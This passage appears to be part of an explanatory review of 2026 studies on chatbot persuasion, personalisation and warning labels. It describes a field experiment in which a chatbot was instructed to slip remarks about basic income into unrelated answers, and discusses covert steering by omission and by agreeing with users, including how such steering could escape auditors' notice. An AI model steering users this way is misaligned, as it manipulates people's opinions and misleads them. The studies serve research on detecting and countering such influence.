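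One voter's conversation also shows how hard it is for a chatbot to judge how much to say. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going over the ballot with ChatGPT, which told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote. When he asked it to "touch on" immigration, ChatGPT described the incumbent senator's positions in some detail but said almost nothing about the challenger's. It explained that it had found less published material about her and didn't want to assume she held her party's usual views. Johnson replied that he had only wanted a brief answer, and ChatGPT conceded that it had given him much more than that. Its caution about the challenger was reasonable, but the answer was still lopsided because the incumbent had a longer public record.

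### What the field experiment leaves open

The eight-week experiment tested one way of steering people, which was to add arguments about a single policy. The chatbot did not adapt the length or style of its replies to persuade people. It could use preferences people had brought from other chatbots, but so could the control group's chatbot, so comparing the groups does not measure the effect of adapting to the user.

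The main obstacle in the experiment may also matter less for other kinds of steering. A chatbot that promotes basic income has to wait for a conversation where the subject is relevant, whereas one that habitually leaves out objections for terse users, or agrees with whatever people write, does so on every disputed question they ask. Each effect might be small, but there would be many more chances to influence the user.

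A company could also tilt answers on many topics towards the left or the right, but Velez and colleagues point out that this would give outside auditors more answers in which to find the bias. They also note that they only gave the chatbot an instruction, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. Such training made chatbots more persuasive in the British experiments. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more guarded than ordinary users.

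### Five days of personalised advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, varied personalisation. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. One group's chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and a second group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about personality, values, politics, work and hobbies. The control group's chatbot had no information about the person beyond the current conversation.

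As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate with and without personalisation, so the increase seems to come from repeated use. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. The gap was 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the questionnaire. Based on the researchers' statistical model, the gap had narrowed by the fifth day to about 0.26 points with memory and 0.19 with the questionnaire, though only the narrowing with the questionnaire was significant.

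Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built a rapport. This can't explain the result for the memory group, because on the first day that group's chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on. As the researchers acknowledge, it differed from the control group's chatbot that day only in its instructions. It was instructed to personalise its replies, and also to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, which the control instructions did not mention.

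The first day therefore accidentally tested the instructions without the personal information. The instructions alone lowered people's interest in the advice almost as much as the instructions and a full profile together. Matching the user's tone may have been the reason, but the instructions differed from the control chatbot's in several ways. To test whether tone was responsible, researchers would have to give the control chatbot the same guidance on tone.

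Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details in users' messages rose faster from day to day in the memory group than in the control group, although people did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If the pattern holds up, users gradually give a chatbot with memory more information to adapt to, without noticing how much they have told it.

The study did not measure opinions on any disputed question, and taking advice about a friend is different from changing one's mind about a policy. But it gives a reason to doubt that personalisation automatically makes a chatbot more influential over several days.

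### Whether users notice

In the eight-week experiment, people in the stealth group rated the chatbot slightly higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points out of 5) and for feeling biased (by 0.12 points). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The overt conversation was much easier to recognise as persuasion. It raised the persuasion rating by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 standard deviations for eight weeks of stealth.

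Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that quietly tried to steer its users could drive some of them away, but the evidence is thin. The drop in the stealth group's stated willingness to continue was only 0.14 points and barely statistically significant. The group trusted the platform as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so their activity doesn't show whether they would have stayed without pay.

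The researchers also compared the two approaches without human readers. They took 437 opening messages that the stealth chatbot had answered with a remark about basic income, and generated a second reply to each under the overt instruction. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of the pairs. Developers use similar models in preference training, so such training might discourage open campaigning more than a brief aside.

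Omission should be harder for a user to notice than either, because the user sees only one version of the answer and nothing in it shows that an objection is missing. A remark about basic income in an answer about household bills is at least visible. Auditors could find omissions by comparing the answers that different users receive.

### Warnings about persuasion and bias

A warning might help users who don't notice persuasion by themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested one on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. A chatbot argued about housing policy in the first and about one of 15 political questions in the second, mostly against the person's initial view. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced,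 that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

The warning reduced opinion change by an estimated 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), but this estimate depends on how the researchers combined their results. When they pooled the reductions in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced opinion change by 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point average without it. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently. The 8.4-point average is also very uncertain (interval 0.5 to 16.3). The warning clearly helped, but the size of its effect is less certain than the 48% estimate suggests.

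In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot was instructed to argue. This made no significant difference beyond the general warning. People still moved towards the chatbot's side when they knew its aim, so its influence did not depend entirely on concealment, which is central to some definitions of manipulation. They may have found its arguments good, or been unable to allow for a bias they knew about.

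DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a more partisan warning. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it in three rounds. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added facts about OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's political donations and statements, and a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

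| Group | Fall in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Reduction in belief change |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | |
| Warning about training data | 0.93 | 23% |
| Warning about training data and Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

In both studies, some of the opinion change was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. If regression accounted for 0.2 of the 1.2 points of change in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, for example, the stronger warning would have removed 0.34 of the remaining 1 point, or 34%.

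The stronger warning seems to have worked by getting people to argue with the chatbot. In the transcripts, those who had read it wrote more and argued back more, and there was little sign that they ignored the chatbot or dismissed its points. This did not necessarily improve their judgment, because the chatbot was defending the mainstream view among economists, and the warning made people more resistant to what was probably a correction. The share of people with strong misconceptions who gave them up completely fell from 34% to 22%.

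The partisan warnings also lowered trust in AI chatbots in general, the stronger one by 0.10 standard deviations. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust from their neutral warning. They estimated a loss of 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval that allows a loss of up to 2.4 points. A neutral warning may therefore lower general trust less, but the two studies differed in their topics and chatbots as well as in the wording.

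Neither study tested whether a warning weakens misleading arguments more than accurate ones, as it should. A useful warning would also have to keep working after people had seen it many times, but participants in both studies read it once, just before a single conversation. Even a reader who takes the warning seriously learns only that an answer may be selective, and still has to find out what it left out.
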